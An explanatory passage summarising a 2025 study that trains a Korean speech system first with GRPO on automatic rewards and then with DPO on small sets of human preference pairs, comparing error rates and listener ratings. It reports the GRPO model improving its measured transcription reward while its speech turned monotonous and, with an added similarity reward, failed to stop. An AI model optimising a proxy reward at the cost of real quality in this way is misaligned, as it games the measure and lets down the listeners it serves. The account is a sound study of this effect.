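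A small set of human labels can also train the policy directly. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) first trained a Korean speech system with GRPO, rewarding accurate transcription and high probability under a model. The character error rate fell from 2.90% to 2.20%, but the speech became monotonous. Ratings based on listeners' pairwise comparisons imply that they would prefer the original system to the GRPO version about 91% of the time. Adding a reward for speaker similarity raised the error rate to 42.6%, and many outputs failed to stop.

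Shin and colleagues then returned to the original system and trained it with Direct Preference Optimization in three rounds, each using 200 new human preference pairs. All three resulting versions had much higher ratings than the GRPO version. Only the second-round version rated above the original system, at 1190 compared with 1150, which implies that listeners would prefer it about 56% of the time. With 596 votes spread over nine systems, that lead is too small to be reliable. Training on human labels avoided the monotony that the automatic reward had caused, but the study does not show that it improved on the original system.
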